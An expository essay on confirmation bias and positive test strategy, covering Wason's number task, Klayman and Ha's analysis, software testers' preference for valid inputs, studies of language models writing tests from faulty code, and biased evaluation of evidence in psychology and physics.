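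Counting cases shows why the advice reverses. Among 1,000 insurance claims, the model misses 45 of the 100 frauds, and since it flags exactly 100 claims, 45 of those must be honest. Among 1,000 borrowers, the bank's model wrongly rejects 80 and wrongly accepts 80. Whenever a hypothesis picks out the right number of cases, it makes equally many mistakes of both kinds, because each true case it leaves out is replaced by a false one. But the two groups differ in size, so the 45 errors among the 100 flagged claims are easier to find than the 45 among the 900 unflagged ones. The tester should look in the smaller group, which is the one the hypothesis picks out if the property is rare and the one it leaves out if the property is common.

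Klayman and Ha believe that people mostly form hypotheses about rare things, such as diseases, and that if 80% of a population had some disease, doctors would study immunity instead. In the same way, the bank would probably describe its model as predicting default, which affects 20% of borrowers. Checking the borrowers who are predicted to default then counts as a positive test. In the handbook chapter *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, McKenzie reports an experiment that supports this view. People who had to phrase an if-then hypothesis tended, often strongly, to phrase it in terms of the rare event.

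The argument also assumes that the hypothesis is about as broad as the true rule, and the one Wason's students held was much too narrow. Three numbers picked at random from a large range have only a one in six chance of being in increasing order, so that property is fairly rare, but a far smaller fraction of sets go up by two. Every set that goes up by two is also increasing, so positive tests can't refute "up by two", while a random set that doesn't go up by two has about a one in six chance of refuting it. A student who changes one feature at a time can do much better than random. Builders risk the same mistake if they take their first idea from one striking example, because that idea may copy features of the example that don't matter.

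Most real rules have exceptions, so a single failure doesn't refute them. Even the best possible fraud model would flag some honest claims. Klayman and Ha extend their analysis by asking how far a test will shift the tester's confidence on average. For a positive test this expected change is

2 × (z+ − e+) × P

where e+ is the share of flagged claims that even the best model would get wrong, and P is the tester's present confidence that this model is the best one. The formula for negative tests has the same form. Suppose that the best model would wrongly flag 20 claims out of 100 and miss 20 frauds among the other 900, and that the insurer puts P at 50%. With z+ still at 45% and z− at 5%, investigating a flagged claim shifts its confidence by 25 percentage points on average, and investigating an unflagged claim by about 3. Exceptions make each result less decisive, but here they don't change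 which test is better.

### What else affects the choice

The choice of test should depend on how serious each kind of error is, as well as on the chance of finding one. Klayman and Ha give the example of a personnel director who worries more about hiring an incompetent person than about turning away a good one. Positive tests suit her because the errors she worries about most are among the people she hired. A health authority dealing with a serious infectious disease worries more about the cases it misses, so it should examine people its screening test has cleared, even if it finds few of them ill.

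The insurer can look for missed fraud more easily by running the model on claims it already knows are fraudulent. The model misses 45 of the 100 frauds, so each of these checks has a 45% chance of exposing a miss, compared with 5% for checking a random unflagged claim. Klayman and Ha treat such checks as part of the same positive test strategy, which includes examining cases where the property is known to be present. Meteorologists use both halves of the strategy when they study places where they expect tornadoes and places where people have seen them.

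Those percentages hold only if the known frauds are typical of all frauds, which they may not be. If the insurer found most of them by investigating claims that an earlier version of the model had flagged, the new version will probably do well on them, and the check will overstate how well it detects fraud.

A similar difficulty affects anyone who acts on a hypothesis while testing it. A university that admits only the applicants it expects to succeed can see how they do, but it never learns how many of the others would have succeeded too. To run negative tests, it would have to admit students it expects to fail. If its judgement is any good, that would lower the quality of the intake, so the university has a reason to stick to positive tests that is unrelated to protecting its beliefs.

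### A simulated research environment

Wason's puzzle is abstract, and his students had little to observe except the experimenter's answers. *Confirmation bias in a simulated research environment* (Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney, 1977) used a task closer to laboratory work. People fired particles at shapes on a computer screen and tried to work out what governed the particles' movement. Only the faint shapes blocked particles, but the first displays suggested that triangles did. Once people had formed a hypothesis, they were shown new displays in pairs and chose one from each pair. One display allowed observations that would probably confirm the hypothesis, and the other allowed them to test alternatives.

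People mostly chose the displays that would confirm their hypothesis, but when they saw clear evidence against it, they generally rejected the hypothesis.

Klayman and Ha's distinction helps explain what was wrong with those choices. In a simplified version of the task, "triangles block particles" and "faint shapes block particles" partly overlap. Firing at a faint triangle is useless, because both ideas predict that it will block the particle. Firing at a faint square or a bright triangle would refute the triangle idea, even though the bright triangle is a positive test. Someone who fired only at triangles could still discover the mistake, as long as some were bright. The experiment gives better evidence of bias than Wason's puzzle does, because people were offered a test of the alternatives and did not choose it.

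### The same puzzle with language models

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Wason's task to eight language models. They ran three of these both with and without written reasoning before each answer, and count each mode as a separate model, for a total of eleven. All eight models, which include GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

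Each game began with three numbers that fitted four different rules, any of which might be the hidden one. For instance, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, mix positive and negative numbers, and include a multiple of three. In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its guess at the rule and then proposed a new set of three numbers. It learned whether the set fitted the hidden rule, but not whether its guess was right. Each model played 80 games in each mode.

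With plain instructions adapted from Wason's, success ranged from 6% of games for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six runs with reasoning averaged 42%, and the five without averaged 19%. Jhaveri and colleagues also calculated a ratio like Wason's, but theirs is a cleaner measure of negative testing because they compared each set only with the model's current guess. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so the models made more positive tests than negative ones in every run.

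GPT-4o found the hidden rule in 11% of games, and in all of those its first guess was right. In the other 71 games its first guess was wrong, and it never found the rule despite 45 rounds of testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was right in only 9% of games, so nearly all of its success came from what it learned by testing.

Runs with more negative tests tended to succeed more often, but the number of negative tests can't be the whole explanation. When the middle-sized Qwen3 model reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 23% to 34% while its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. The largest Qwen3 model showed the same pattern. Reasoning must have helped them in some other way, perhaps by improving their guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues also acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point, and note that the hidden rules in their own study were generally broad, which favours negative tests, as Wason's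 rule did.

Some newer models behave differently. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. A model might see three vertebrates and have to work out that the hidden category is "animal". Across 12 models, those without a reasoning mode mostly made 66% to 82% positive tests, and the best of them solved 41% of games. GPT-5.2-Chat made only 27% positive tests and solved 75%. Bertolazzi and colleagues call the share of positive tests "confirmation bias". That label is fair only because they designed the games so that a natural first guess would be too narrow. When they checked each turn against Klayman and Ha's five relations, the guess lay inside the true category more than half the time for almost every model.

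We can avoid this difficulty by measuring whether a test could separate rival explanations, regardless of whether the test is positive or negative. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, where AI agents experimented on simulated gene networks. They found that 24.1% of the agents' experiments could tell the real fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random.

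### When the choice of tests is biased

A preference for positive tests is a sensible default for someone who is studying something fairly rare, has a hypothesis that covers roughly as many cases as the true rule, and can't easily work out a better test. It also takes little effort to follow. McKenzie, drawing on later work by Klayman, argues that even Wason's students did nothing wrong by trying sets they expected to fit, and that their mistake was forgetting, when they judged the results, that such sets could never show their rule to be too narrow. A student who said "every set I tried that goes up by two has fitted, and I haven't tried any others" would have been testing inefficiently but not overconfident.

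Experiments with imaginary creatures also suggest that people care about more than getting a yes. McKenzie describes a planet with equal numbers of Gloms and Fizos, where 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos gurgle a lot, while 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops. Asking about gurgling and asking about hula hoops are equally informative ways to find out whether a creature is a Glom. For both questions, one answer favours Glom by a likelihood ratio of 9 to 5 and the other counts against it by 5 to 1. People prefer to ask about gurgling, where a Glom would probably say yes, and this loses them no information. When some questions are more informative than others, that strongly affects which ones people choose.

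The choice of test is biased when people prefer a question that can't separate their hypothesis from its rivals. In studies that Klayman and Ha discuss, people asked to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers, because the question assumes the person would want to liven up a party. "Are you shy?" is a much better question for testing whether someone is an introvert, although it too is a positive test. The builder who tests her spreadsheet on the same figures she used to adjust it makes the same mistake.

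Avoiding an informative test because the hypothesis might fail it is also bias, as is drawing a conclusion that the chosen tests could not have contradicted. Suppose the insurer investigates 50 flagged claims and finds that 40 are fraudulent. It can reasonably report that about four in five of the model's flags are right. But it has no evidence that the model catches most fraud, because nobody has checked the claims the model did not flag.

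## Positive tests in software testing

Unlike Wason's students, software testers usually have a specification of what the program should do with at least some inputs. Since 1994, experimenters have found that testers mostly check what the specification covers, a tendency researchers call positive test bias. The name comes from the psychology of hypothesis testing, but a test that software researchers call negative may be positive in Klayman and Ha's sense.

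### What counts as a negative test

Suppose a web form has a field for the applicant's age. Its specification requires the field to accept whole ages from 18 to 65 and to show an error message for younger or older ones.

Under Klayman and Ha's definition, whether a test is positive depends on the hypothesis. If the tester's hypothesis is that the program accepts only ages 18 to 65, entering 40 is a positive test and entering 17 is a negative one. If the hypothesis is that the program follows its specification, both tests are positive, because the hypothesis predicts correct behaviour in both cases. Every test of this second hypothesis is positive, so even a tester who is trying hard to break the program never runs a negative test of it.

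Software researchers instead classify tests by whether the input is valid or whether the specification covers the case. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) treated tests with valid inputs as positive and tests with invalid inputs as negative. *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development* (Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark) called a test negative if it used the program in a way the requirements didn't cover. *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias* (Salman, Turhan and Vegas, 2018) used neither term, calling a test "consistent" if it checked behaviour set out in the specification, including rejecting a bad input, and "inconsistent" if it went beyond the specification.

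| Test of the age field | Klayman and Ha, if the hypothesis is "accepts 18 to 65 and nothing else" | Leventhal and colleagues | Salman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter 40 | Positive | Positive | Consistent |
| Enter 17 | Negative | Negative | Consistent |
| Enter the word "forty" | Negative | Negative | Inconsistent |
| Enter 40 and click "submit" twice | Positive | Positive | Inconsistent |

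The specification's wording also affects the last column. If the specification left out the error message, entering 17 would count as inconsistent, even though the tester would be doing the same thing. Counts of negative tests from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### When a preference for valid inputs misses faults

A tester's preference for valid inputs can hide some faults but not others. If a programmer writes "older than 18" instead of "18 or older", an age field will reject 18-year-olds, and only the valid input 18 can expose the fault. If the programmer forgets the upper limit, the field will accept ages above it, such as 70, and the tester has to enter one of those ages to find the fault. If the program crashes when someone types "forty", the tester will find the crash only by typing something that isn't a number.

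A tester who enters 30, 40 and 50 misses all three faults. No valid input can reveal the second or third, and these inputs miss the first because none of them is 18. Ten different ages picked at random from the 48 valid ones would include 18 only about 21% of the time. A tester who enters 17, 18, 65 and 66 finds both faults in the age limits with four tests, two of them valid. A tester who entered only invalid inputs would never find out that the form rejects every 18-year-old.

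Programmers usually run their code on ordinary inputs as they write it and fix whatever breaks. The faults that remain when formal testing starts are therefore more likely to involve boundaries, invalid inputs and situations that nobody described. If so, another test with a typical valid input will probably pass even if the program is faulty.

### How closely testers follow the specification

Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, found in two experiments that people with different levels of expertise tended to test only what the software should do according to its specification. *Influence of confirmation biases of developers on software quality* (Calikli and Bener, 2013) reports that testers in this research were four times as likely to choose a positive test as a negative one.

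Teasley and colleagues report that expertise and a more complete specification each reduced the bias toward positive tests somewhat. Calikli and Bener, describing the same result, say that experienced testers were as biased as novices. The experiments provide little evidence about seasoned professionals because the "advanced" testers were final-year and graduate students in computer science.

Leventhal and colleagues then varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification, and whether the program contained errors. Testers favoured positive tests in every condition, though more expertise and fuller specifications again reduced the preference. In some cases the presence of errors made the preference stronger, even though finding an error might be expected to prompt testers to look for others with more unusual inputs. In a second study, people talked aloud as they tested, and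 their comments suggested that they took their hypotheses from the specification.

That would explain why fuller specifications help. The fullest ones in this research described what the program should do with invalid inputs as well as valid ones. Someone who works through such a document line by line will run more negative tests without becoming more sceptical. Salman and colleagues conclude that testing only what is in the specification does little harm if the specification is complete, which it rarely is.

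The researchers decided whether the programs contained errors, so the testers had no work of their own to protect. Wanting one's own program to succeed therefore can't explain their preference for positive tests, although it might strengthen that preference in developers who test their own code. Calikli and Bener assume that such developers behave in the same way as these testers, which is likely but is an extrapolation.

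### Time pressure

Salman and colleagues asked 42 master's students at the University of Oulu in Finland to design tests for MusicFone, an app that recommends musicians and plans trips to their concerts. The students worked from a specification and a screenshot. Half had 30 minutes with regular reminders of the time, and the rest had 60 minutes without reminders. Their lecturers had encouraged them in every class to think of inconsistent tests, such as checking whether a concert itinerary still works after the user has travelled somewhere else.

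To measure bias, the researchers listed 18 possible consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones, and gave each student the score

c/18 − i/50

where c and i are the numbers of consistent and inconsistent tests the student designed. Zero means that the student covered the same share of both lists. All 42 students scored above zero.

A score of zero is hard to reach, however. A student with five tests of each kind scores 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18. A student with five consistent tests would need about 14 inconsistent ones to reach zero, but students designed about nine tests each on average. The score also depends on how many inconsistent tests the researchers could think of, and they added 13 to their list after reading the students' work. But by raw count, students still designed far more consistent tests than inconsistent ones, and some designed no inconsistent tests.

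The students with less time felt more pressure, with a median rating of 83 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 55 in the other group. But they were not significantly more biased, and the group with more time had a slightly higher average bias score. That group designed 197 tests, and the group with less time designed 174. Of the 23 extra tests, 21 were consistent ones, so the students with more time had mostly used it to cover more of the specification.

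The experiment had only 21 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) repeated it three times and combined the results with those of the original. The combined results showed that time pressure significantly increased the bias. The effect differed between sites, and the researchers could not explain the differences by any site characteristic they examined. The combined result deserves more weight than the original one, but it does not reliably predict how a deadline would affect the bias in a particular company.

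In the Oulu experiment, nobody wrote the program under test or ran the tests, so we can't infer from the bias score how many faults the students would have missed.

### Do negative tests find more faults?

Čaušević and colleagues did count failures. Fourteen master's students each wrote a bowling score calculator and tests for it. All the programs had the same interface, so the researchers could run each student's tests on every other student's program.

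The students' 146 positive tests exposed errors 226 times, or about 1.5 times per test, while their 71 negative tests did so 348 times, or about 4.9 times per test. In *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*, Čaušević, Shukla and colleagues (2013) found a larger difference among volunteers employed by the Indian software company Infosys. Negative tests made up 29% of their tests but revealed 71% of the defects, so the average negative test revealed about six times as many defects as the average positive one.

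This is the best evidence that testers miss faults when they write too few negative tests, but it probably overstates the benefit of adding more. When several programmers made the same mistake, the student experiment counted it once for each program and each test that exposed it. Negative tests also covered behaviour outside the requirements, so the student writing one had to decide what the right behaviour was. If one student expected an error message for an impossible score and another programmed the field to ignore it, the test would record a failure even though the requirements didn't say which was right. The researchers removed seven tests whose expected results were wrong, but such disagreements are harder to settle.

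The students were testing programs they had built, but the failures occurred in other people's programs. A programmer who thinks of testing an impossible score has probably also written code to handle it, so the test will pass on that programmer's own program and fail on one written by someone who never thought of it. These figures may therefore overstate how much builders gain from their own negative tests. They would gain more from negative tests that someone else thought of.

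### Developers' puzzle scores and defects

In *Preliminary analysis of the effects of confirmation bias on software defect density*, Calikli and Bener (2010) asked whether biased developers produce faultier software. They studied a team at a large European telecommunications company. The developers did Wason's number puzzle and written problems based on his selection task, in which people choose which cases to check to test an if-then rule. The researchers calculated several measures of confirmation bias from the answers.

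They used the company's records to identify 124 groups of one or more developers who had created or changed the same files. They calculated each group's defect density, the share of its files that contained defects. A statistical model based on the puzzle measures accounted for 42% of the variation in defect density, after an adjustment for the number of measures. The estimate fell to about 33% for groups outside the data used to fit the model.

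These are high percentages for a few puzzles, but Calikli and Bener cautioned that the measures "are not direct indicators" of defect density, since many other things affect it. The 124 groups came from one team, so the same people presumably belonged to many of them, which makes the sample less informative than 124 independent groups would be. The definition of confirmation bias was also broad, covering both the tendency to seek confirmation and a lack of skill in finding ways to make code fail. Developers who reason well about puzzles may write better code for the same reason, so their choice of tests may not explain the result.

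In their 2013 article, Calikli and Bener used puzzle measures to predict which parts of a program would contain defects, using five datasets from two Turkish companies. Predictions based only on the puzzle measures were as good as those based only on properties of the code or only on how much the code had changed. A manager could therefore use these measures to decide where to send testers without knowing why the measures work.

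The review *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017) states that confirmation bias in software testing increases production defects. Correlations alone can't establish this effect; researchers would have to change how developers choose their tests and then count the defects that reach users.

### Tests written from faulty code

Language models now write both programs and the tests for them, often in the same conversation. Suppose a model writes the age field so that it rejects 18-year-olds, and the user then asks for tests. The model may read the faulty condition in its code and write a test that enters 18 and expects an error message. The faulty program would pass this test and a correct one would fail.

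Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3, write programs for three standard collections of Python problems. From the programs that gave wrong answers, they discarded those with obvious faults and selected the hardest remaining fault for each problem. The models then wrote tests. A set of tests counted as detecting a fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

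Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from only the task description. All five models did better without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points. The models were small or older, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The rates apply to faults that the researchers had chosen because they were hard to find.

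The researchers also gave models the code in a new conversation, with or without the task description. Adding the description improved detection by only 1.9 points on average, which suggests that the models relied mostly on the code once they could see it. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to check their own tests, did not close the gap. They wrote better tests even from a deliberately vague description than from the full description combined with the faulty code.

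Developers' usual tools can make the problem worse. Many test generators repair or discard any test that fails on the existing code, so every test they keep passes whether the code is right or wrong. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, as it does in Pryor's tautologous tests.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied the effect in three large open-source projects. They inserted faults that the existing tests missed into 145 past changes to the projects' code, then had a language model write tests for the changed code. Between 8% and 17% of the new tests required the faulty behaviour in order to pass, while 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that required faulty behaviour still required it. When a developer corrects such a fault, the test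 fails, so the correction looks like a new mistake.

### A copied answer is not a positive test

A tester who prefers positive tests may choose inputs that can't expose the fault, even when they know the correct result for every test. In the age field, for example, they might enter 40 and expect the program to accept it. A separate problem is copying the expected result from the code, which can make a tester miss the fault even with the right input. They might enter 18 and expect an error message because the code produces one.

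Konstantinou and colleagues separated the two by also counting the faults that the tests triggered. A test triggers a fault when its input makes the faulty program and the correct one give different outputs, whatever answer the test expects. Tests written from the task description alone detected the most faults but often triggered the fewest. Tests written by models that had seen the code were triggering faults but apparently accepting the wrong output. The researchers did not check the expected answers directly, but neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran could explain the difference. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it saw the code and checked its own work, and 4,374 when it saw only the description, yet the smaller set detected more faults.

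Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, found a wider gap with 6,066 hard faults in programs written by language models. Generated test sets triggered 32% to 39% of the faults on average but detected only 1% to 2%. When the researchers hid the code and had models work out the expected answers from the task description, detection improved by only about 6.6 percentage points. Copying was therefore only part of the problem, as the models also had trouble working out the right answers.

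Language models can also choose a narrow range of tests. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT showed the same kind of confirmation bias as Salman's students when it designed tests. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, studied three services that AI agents had built correctly, so the agents' tests had no wrong behaviour to copy. The researchers then put 46 faults into the services. The agents' own tests missed some faults that involved subtle interactions between operations, and tests by an agent that had not seen the services being built caught more of them.

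The two problems need different fixes. Adding 17, 70 and "forty" to the tests of the age field helps only if the tester knows what should happen in each case. A tester who instead runs the program and records its output as the expected answer won't learn whether that output is correct. Developers can still use the recorded answers to detect when a later change accidentally alters the program's behaviour.

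## Confirmation bias in reading results

A tester who has picked a good input and knows the correct output can still misread the result. A tester with disconfirmation bias accepts a pass at once but questions a failure, explains it away or runs the test again. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found this bias in people who read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants argued against the ones they disagreed with and accepted the others uncritically.

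Rerunning only the failures biases an otherwise fair test. Suppose a test sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the program, such as a slow network, so that a sound program passes 95% of the time and a faulty one 50%. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, in favor of the program being sound. If the tester repeats a failed test up to twice and reports a pass if any run succeeds, a sound program will almost always pass, but a faulty one will pass 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of the time. The tester had a decent reason for each rerun, because the network might have been slow, but the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.14, which makes the reported pass very weak evidence that the program is sound.

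### Two studies of the death penalty

In the best-known experiment on biased reading, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) selected 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read two invented studies, one that found the death penalty deters murder and one that found no deterrent effect. One study compared murder rates in states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared rates in the same states before and after they adopted it. Lord and colleagues swapped the methods for half the students, so a general preference for one method can't explain the results. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe this design in detail and repeated it online in 2014.

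The students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. The table gives the average ratings in both experiments.

| Finding of the invented study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| It does not | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each preferred the study that agreed with them, and justified the preference by citing the studies' methods. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, quotes two supporters on a study that compared states. One had read that the study showed deterrence, and praised its "carefully selected group of states". The other had read that it showed none, and complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states". Edwards and Smith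 (1996) later found that people scrutinise arguments against their beliefs more than arguments for them, which would explain why they find more flaws in the former.

Lord and colleagues also reported that the mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart. When asked how their attitudes had changed, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents less favourable, by 1.7. This finding is much weaker because every student read both studies, so there was no comparison group of similar students who had read something else. Guess and Coppock got the same pattern from people who read both studies, but they also randomly assigned others to receive different amounts of evidence for each side. Both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, by Kuhn and Lao (1996),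 found that people only occasionally move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence.

People can therefore judge evidence unfairly and still learn from it. A builder who calls a failed test badly designed may still trust the model a little less afterwards, so we shouldn't assume that someone who complains about a result has ignored it.

### The mistake in Mahoney's manuscript

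Professional reviewers show a similar double standard. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short article about an invented experiment to 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist psychology journal, and 67 returned a review. The experiment tested whether rewarding children for solving puzzles undermines their interest once the rewards stop, an effect most behaviourists denied. All the reviewers read the same introduction and method, but Mahoney randomly varied the results.

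Reviewers rated the method 4.2 out of 6 on average when the results supported behaviourism, and 2.4 when Mahoney had swapped the labels on the graph so that the same data went against it. Their recommendations on publication averaged 3.2 for the welcome results and 1.8 for the unwelcome ones. Reviewers who saw no results averaged 3.4, so the welcome results did not raise the publication score above that of an article without results.

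The manuscript also contained an accidental mistake. It described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and reported results for twelve. Ten of the 14 reviewers given unwelcome results noticed the problem, compared with three of the 12 given welcome results. Scepticism helped reviewers catch a real error, but those who liked the results would usually have missed it.

Those counts are so small that the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more reviewer with welcome results had noticed the mistake. Two other groups of reviewers read ambiguous results with a discussion section that argued for or against behaviourism. The mistake was noticed by 54% of reviewers when the discussion favoured behaviourism and 29% when it opposed it, the opposite of what we would expect from disconfirmation bias. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from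 their link to the journal and did not include reviewers from the opposing camp. The reviewers' ratings of the method are better evidence of bias than whether they noticed the mistake.

### Unwelcome or merely unexpected?

Mahoney's experiment can't separate the effect of wanting a result from the effect of expecting it, because behaviourists neither wanted nor expected rewards to do harm. The difference matters because people have a reason to suspect an error when a result is surprising, but not when it is merely disappointing. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, distinguishes motivated bias, in which people defend something they want to believe, from unmotivated bias, which appears even when they have no stake in the answer. He argues that both are well documented.

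Ditto and Lopez (1992), in *Motivated Skepticism*, tried to isolate the effect of wanting a particular result. In one experiment, people dabbed saliva on a paper strip that supposedly tested for an enzyme but never changed colour. Ditto and Lopez told some participants that an unchanged strip meant they lacked the enzyme and were at greater risk of disease, and told others that it meant they were fine. Those who got bad news waited about half a minute longer before accepting that the test was over. About half of them tested themselves again, compared with fewer than one in five of those who got good news.

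A healthy student has some reason to doubt a sign of disease, so surprise may account for part of this. Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. Participants turned over cards with information about a student's intelligence, nearly all of it unflattering, and could stop once they reached a conclusion. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News, says that those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say, while those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day". Liking someone is poor evidence of his intelligence, so expectation should have made little difference.

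Across many experiments the effect is consistent but modest. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, combined studies in which liberals and conservatives judged information that did or didn't suit their politics. The average correlation between political fit and judgement was 0.245, or about 6% of the variation in the judgements. Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. Political loyalty may not be a good guide to how strongly people feel about their own models.

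### How scientists treat surprising data

In *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004), Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues studied scientists who could check a result instead of only rating it. They analysed recordings of 12 weekly meetings in three leading molecular biology laboratories. The scientists discussed 417 experimental results, 223 of which contradicted their predictions.

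The scientists typically moved on to the next experiment when a result matched their prediction, but looked for an explanation when it didn't. At first they blamed the method, for example a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of the 223 surprises (88%) and considered changing their theory for the other 27. They followed up 154 of the surprises with further experiments, and the surprising result appeared again in 84. They then offered theoretical explanations for 51 of these (61%) and still blamed the method for the other 33.

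The scientists' suspicion of surprising results seems reasonable. In interviews, they said that experimental methods often go wrong, and 70 of the 154 surprises they followed up did not recur. This suggests that their suspicion was often justified, although in some cases the second experiment could have been the one that went wrong. They also changed their minds when the evidence persisted, which someone fixed on a first explanation would not do.

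Nobody knows how many of the 194 expected results would have recurred, because the scientists had little reason to repeat them. If one in five was a fluke, the laboratories accepted about 39 false results, all of which agreed with the scientists' theories.

Fugelsang and colleagues then tested 32 people under controlled conditions. Participants read a theory about whether a red pill should make patients happy, then saw data from 40 patients. After every ten patients, they rated how likely it was that the pill worked. Strong data raised their ratings by 2.03 points on a five-point scale when the theory was plausible, but by only 1.27 points when it was implausible. This gap was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40. With so few participants, a smaller gap may have remained, but seeing more data clearly reduced how much participants discounted it when the theory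 was implausible.

### Revising a procedure until it works

*Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986) describes how a researcher who fails to get the predicted result must either report the failure or assume that the theory is still right and try again. Researchers often try again, by analysing the data differently, collecting more or changing the procedure, then stop and publish when the prediction comes true. Repeating an experiment is a fair check if the researcher keeps the procedure the same or compares the old procedure with the new one.

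If the theory is false and each attempt has a 5% chance of seeming to support it, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one apparent success. Greenwald and colleagues mention this problem, but their main argument applies even when the final result is real. That result may depend on a detail the researcher introduced along the way. Since nobody has compared the final procedure with the abandoned ones, nobody knows which detail mattered, and the published conclusion is too general.

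Greenwald and colleagues' main example is the sleeper effect, in which a message from an untrustworthy source becomes more persuasive over time. Psychologists first reported it in 1949, and textbooks soon explained it by saying that people forget the source faster than the message. In 1971 a reviewer pointed out that nobody had good evidence for the effect. Seven experiments published in 1974 failed to find it, then another team found it and repeated the finding in 1978. After 16 experiments of their own, Greenwald's group worked out why the results conflicted. The effect appeared when people read the message before learning that its source was untrustworthy, but not when they learned this first. Greenwald and colleagues think researchers could have discovered this much sooner if they had asked under what conditions the effect occurs instead of whether it exists.

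Suppose an analyst tests a sales model on last year's figures and gets a poor match. The analyst tries removing December, then smoothing the data, then dropping the smallest shops, and the fourth version fits. Small shops may really behave differently, or four attempts may have been enough to match one year's figures by luck. If the analyst reports only the final version, a reader can't judge which is more likely.

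Greenwald and colleagues accept that confirmation bias can be useful, particularly when nobody has a better theory. They also concede that they ignored evidence against confirmation bias in their opening survey of it.

### Do measurements drift towards the accepted value?

Physical constants offer an unusual chance to study these habits, because later, more precise measurements show how wrong the earlier ones were. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared historical measurements and recommended values with later ones and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 ± 4 kilometres per second. The value now in use is 299,792.458, which differs from his by about four times his stated uncertainty.

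Biased reading could produce this pattern. A physicist who gets a result far from the accepted value searches for mistakes, corrects one and searches again, while a colleague who gets the accepted value publishes. But physicists can also underestimate their errors by overlooking a fault in their equipment. Youden complained in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their estimated errors. If physicists had been adjusting their work to agree with one another, their results should have agreed too well. With honest, independent errors, about a third of results should fall more than one standard error from the true value, so a much tighter cluster would suggest adjustment.

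The best-known story of such a cluster is about the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured it in 1913 by watching charged oil drops move through air, and his value was slightly too low. In a 1974 speech, Richard Feynman said that each later value was a little higher than the last because physicists looked for errors when they got a number far above Millikan's and looked less hard when they got one close to it. Greenwald and colleagues cite Feynman for examples of confirmation bias in physics.

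The published values don't climb steadily, at least up to 1929. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* lists these figures for those years, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Source | Value | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | 1.5920 | 0.0030 |
| 1917 | Millikan | 1.5920 | 0.0032 |
| 1928 | Wadlund, from X-ray wavelengths | 1.5924 | 0.0023 |
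| 1929 | Birge, a review of physical constants | 1.5911 | 0.0016 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | 1.5988 | 0.0048 |

The measured values of the electron's charge stayed almost flat for 16 years and then jumped. According to SciPython, physicists had accepted by the 1930s that X-ray experiments gave a more accurate value than oil drops. A new method therefore did more to correct the value than a series of small, cautious revisions.

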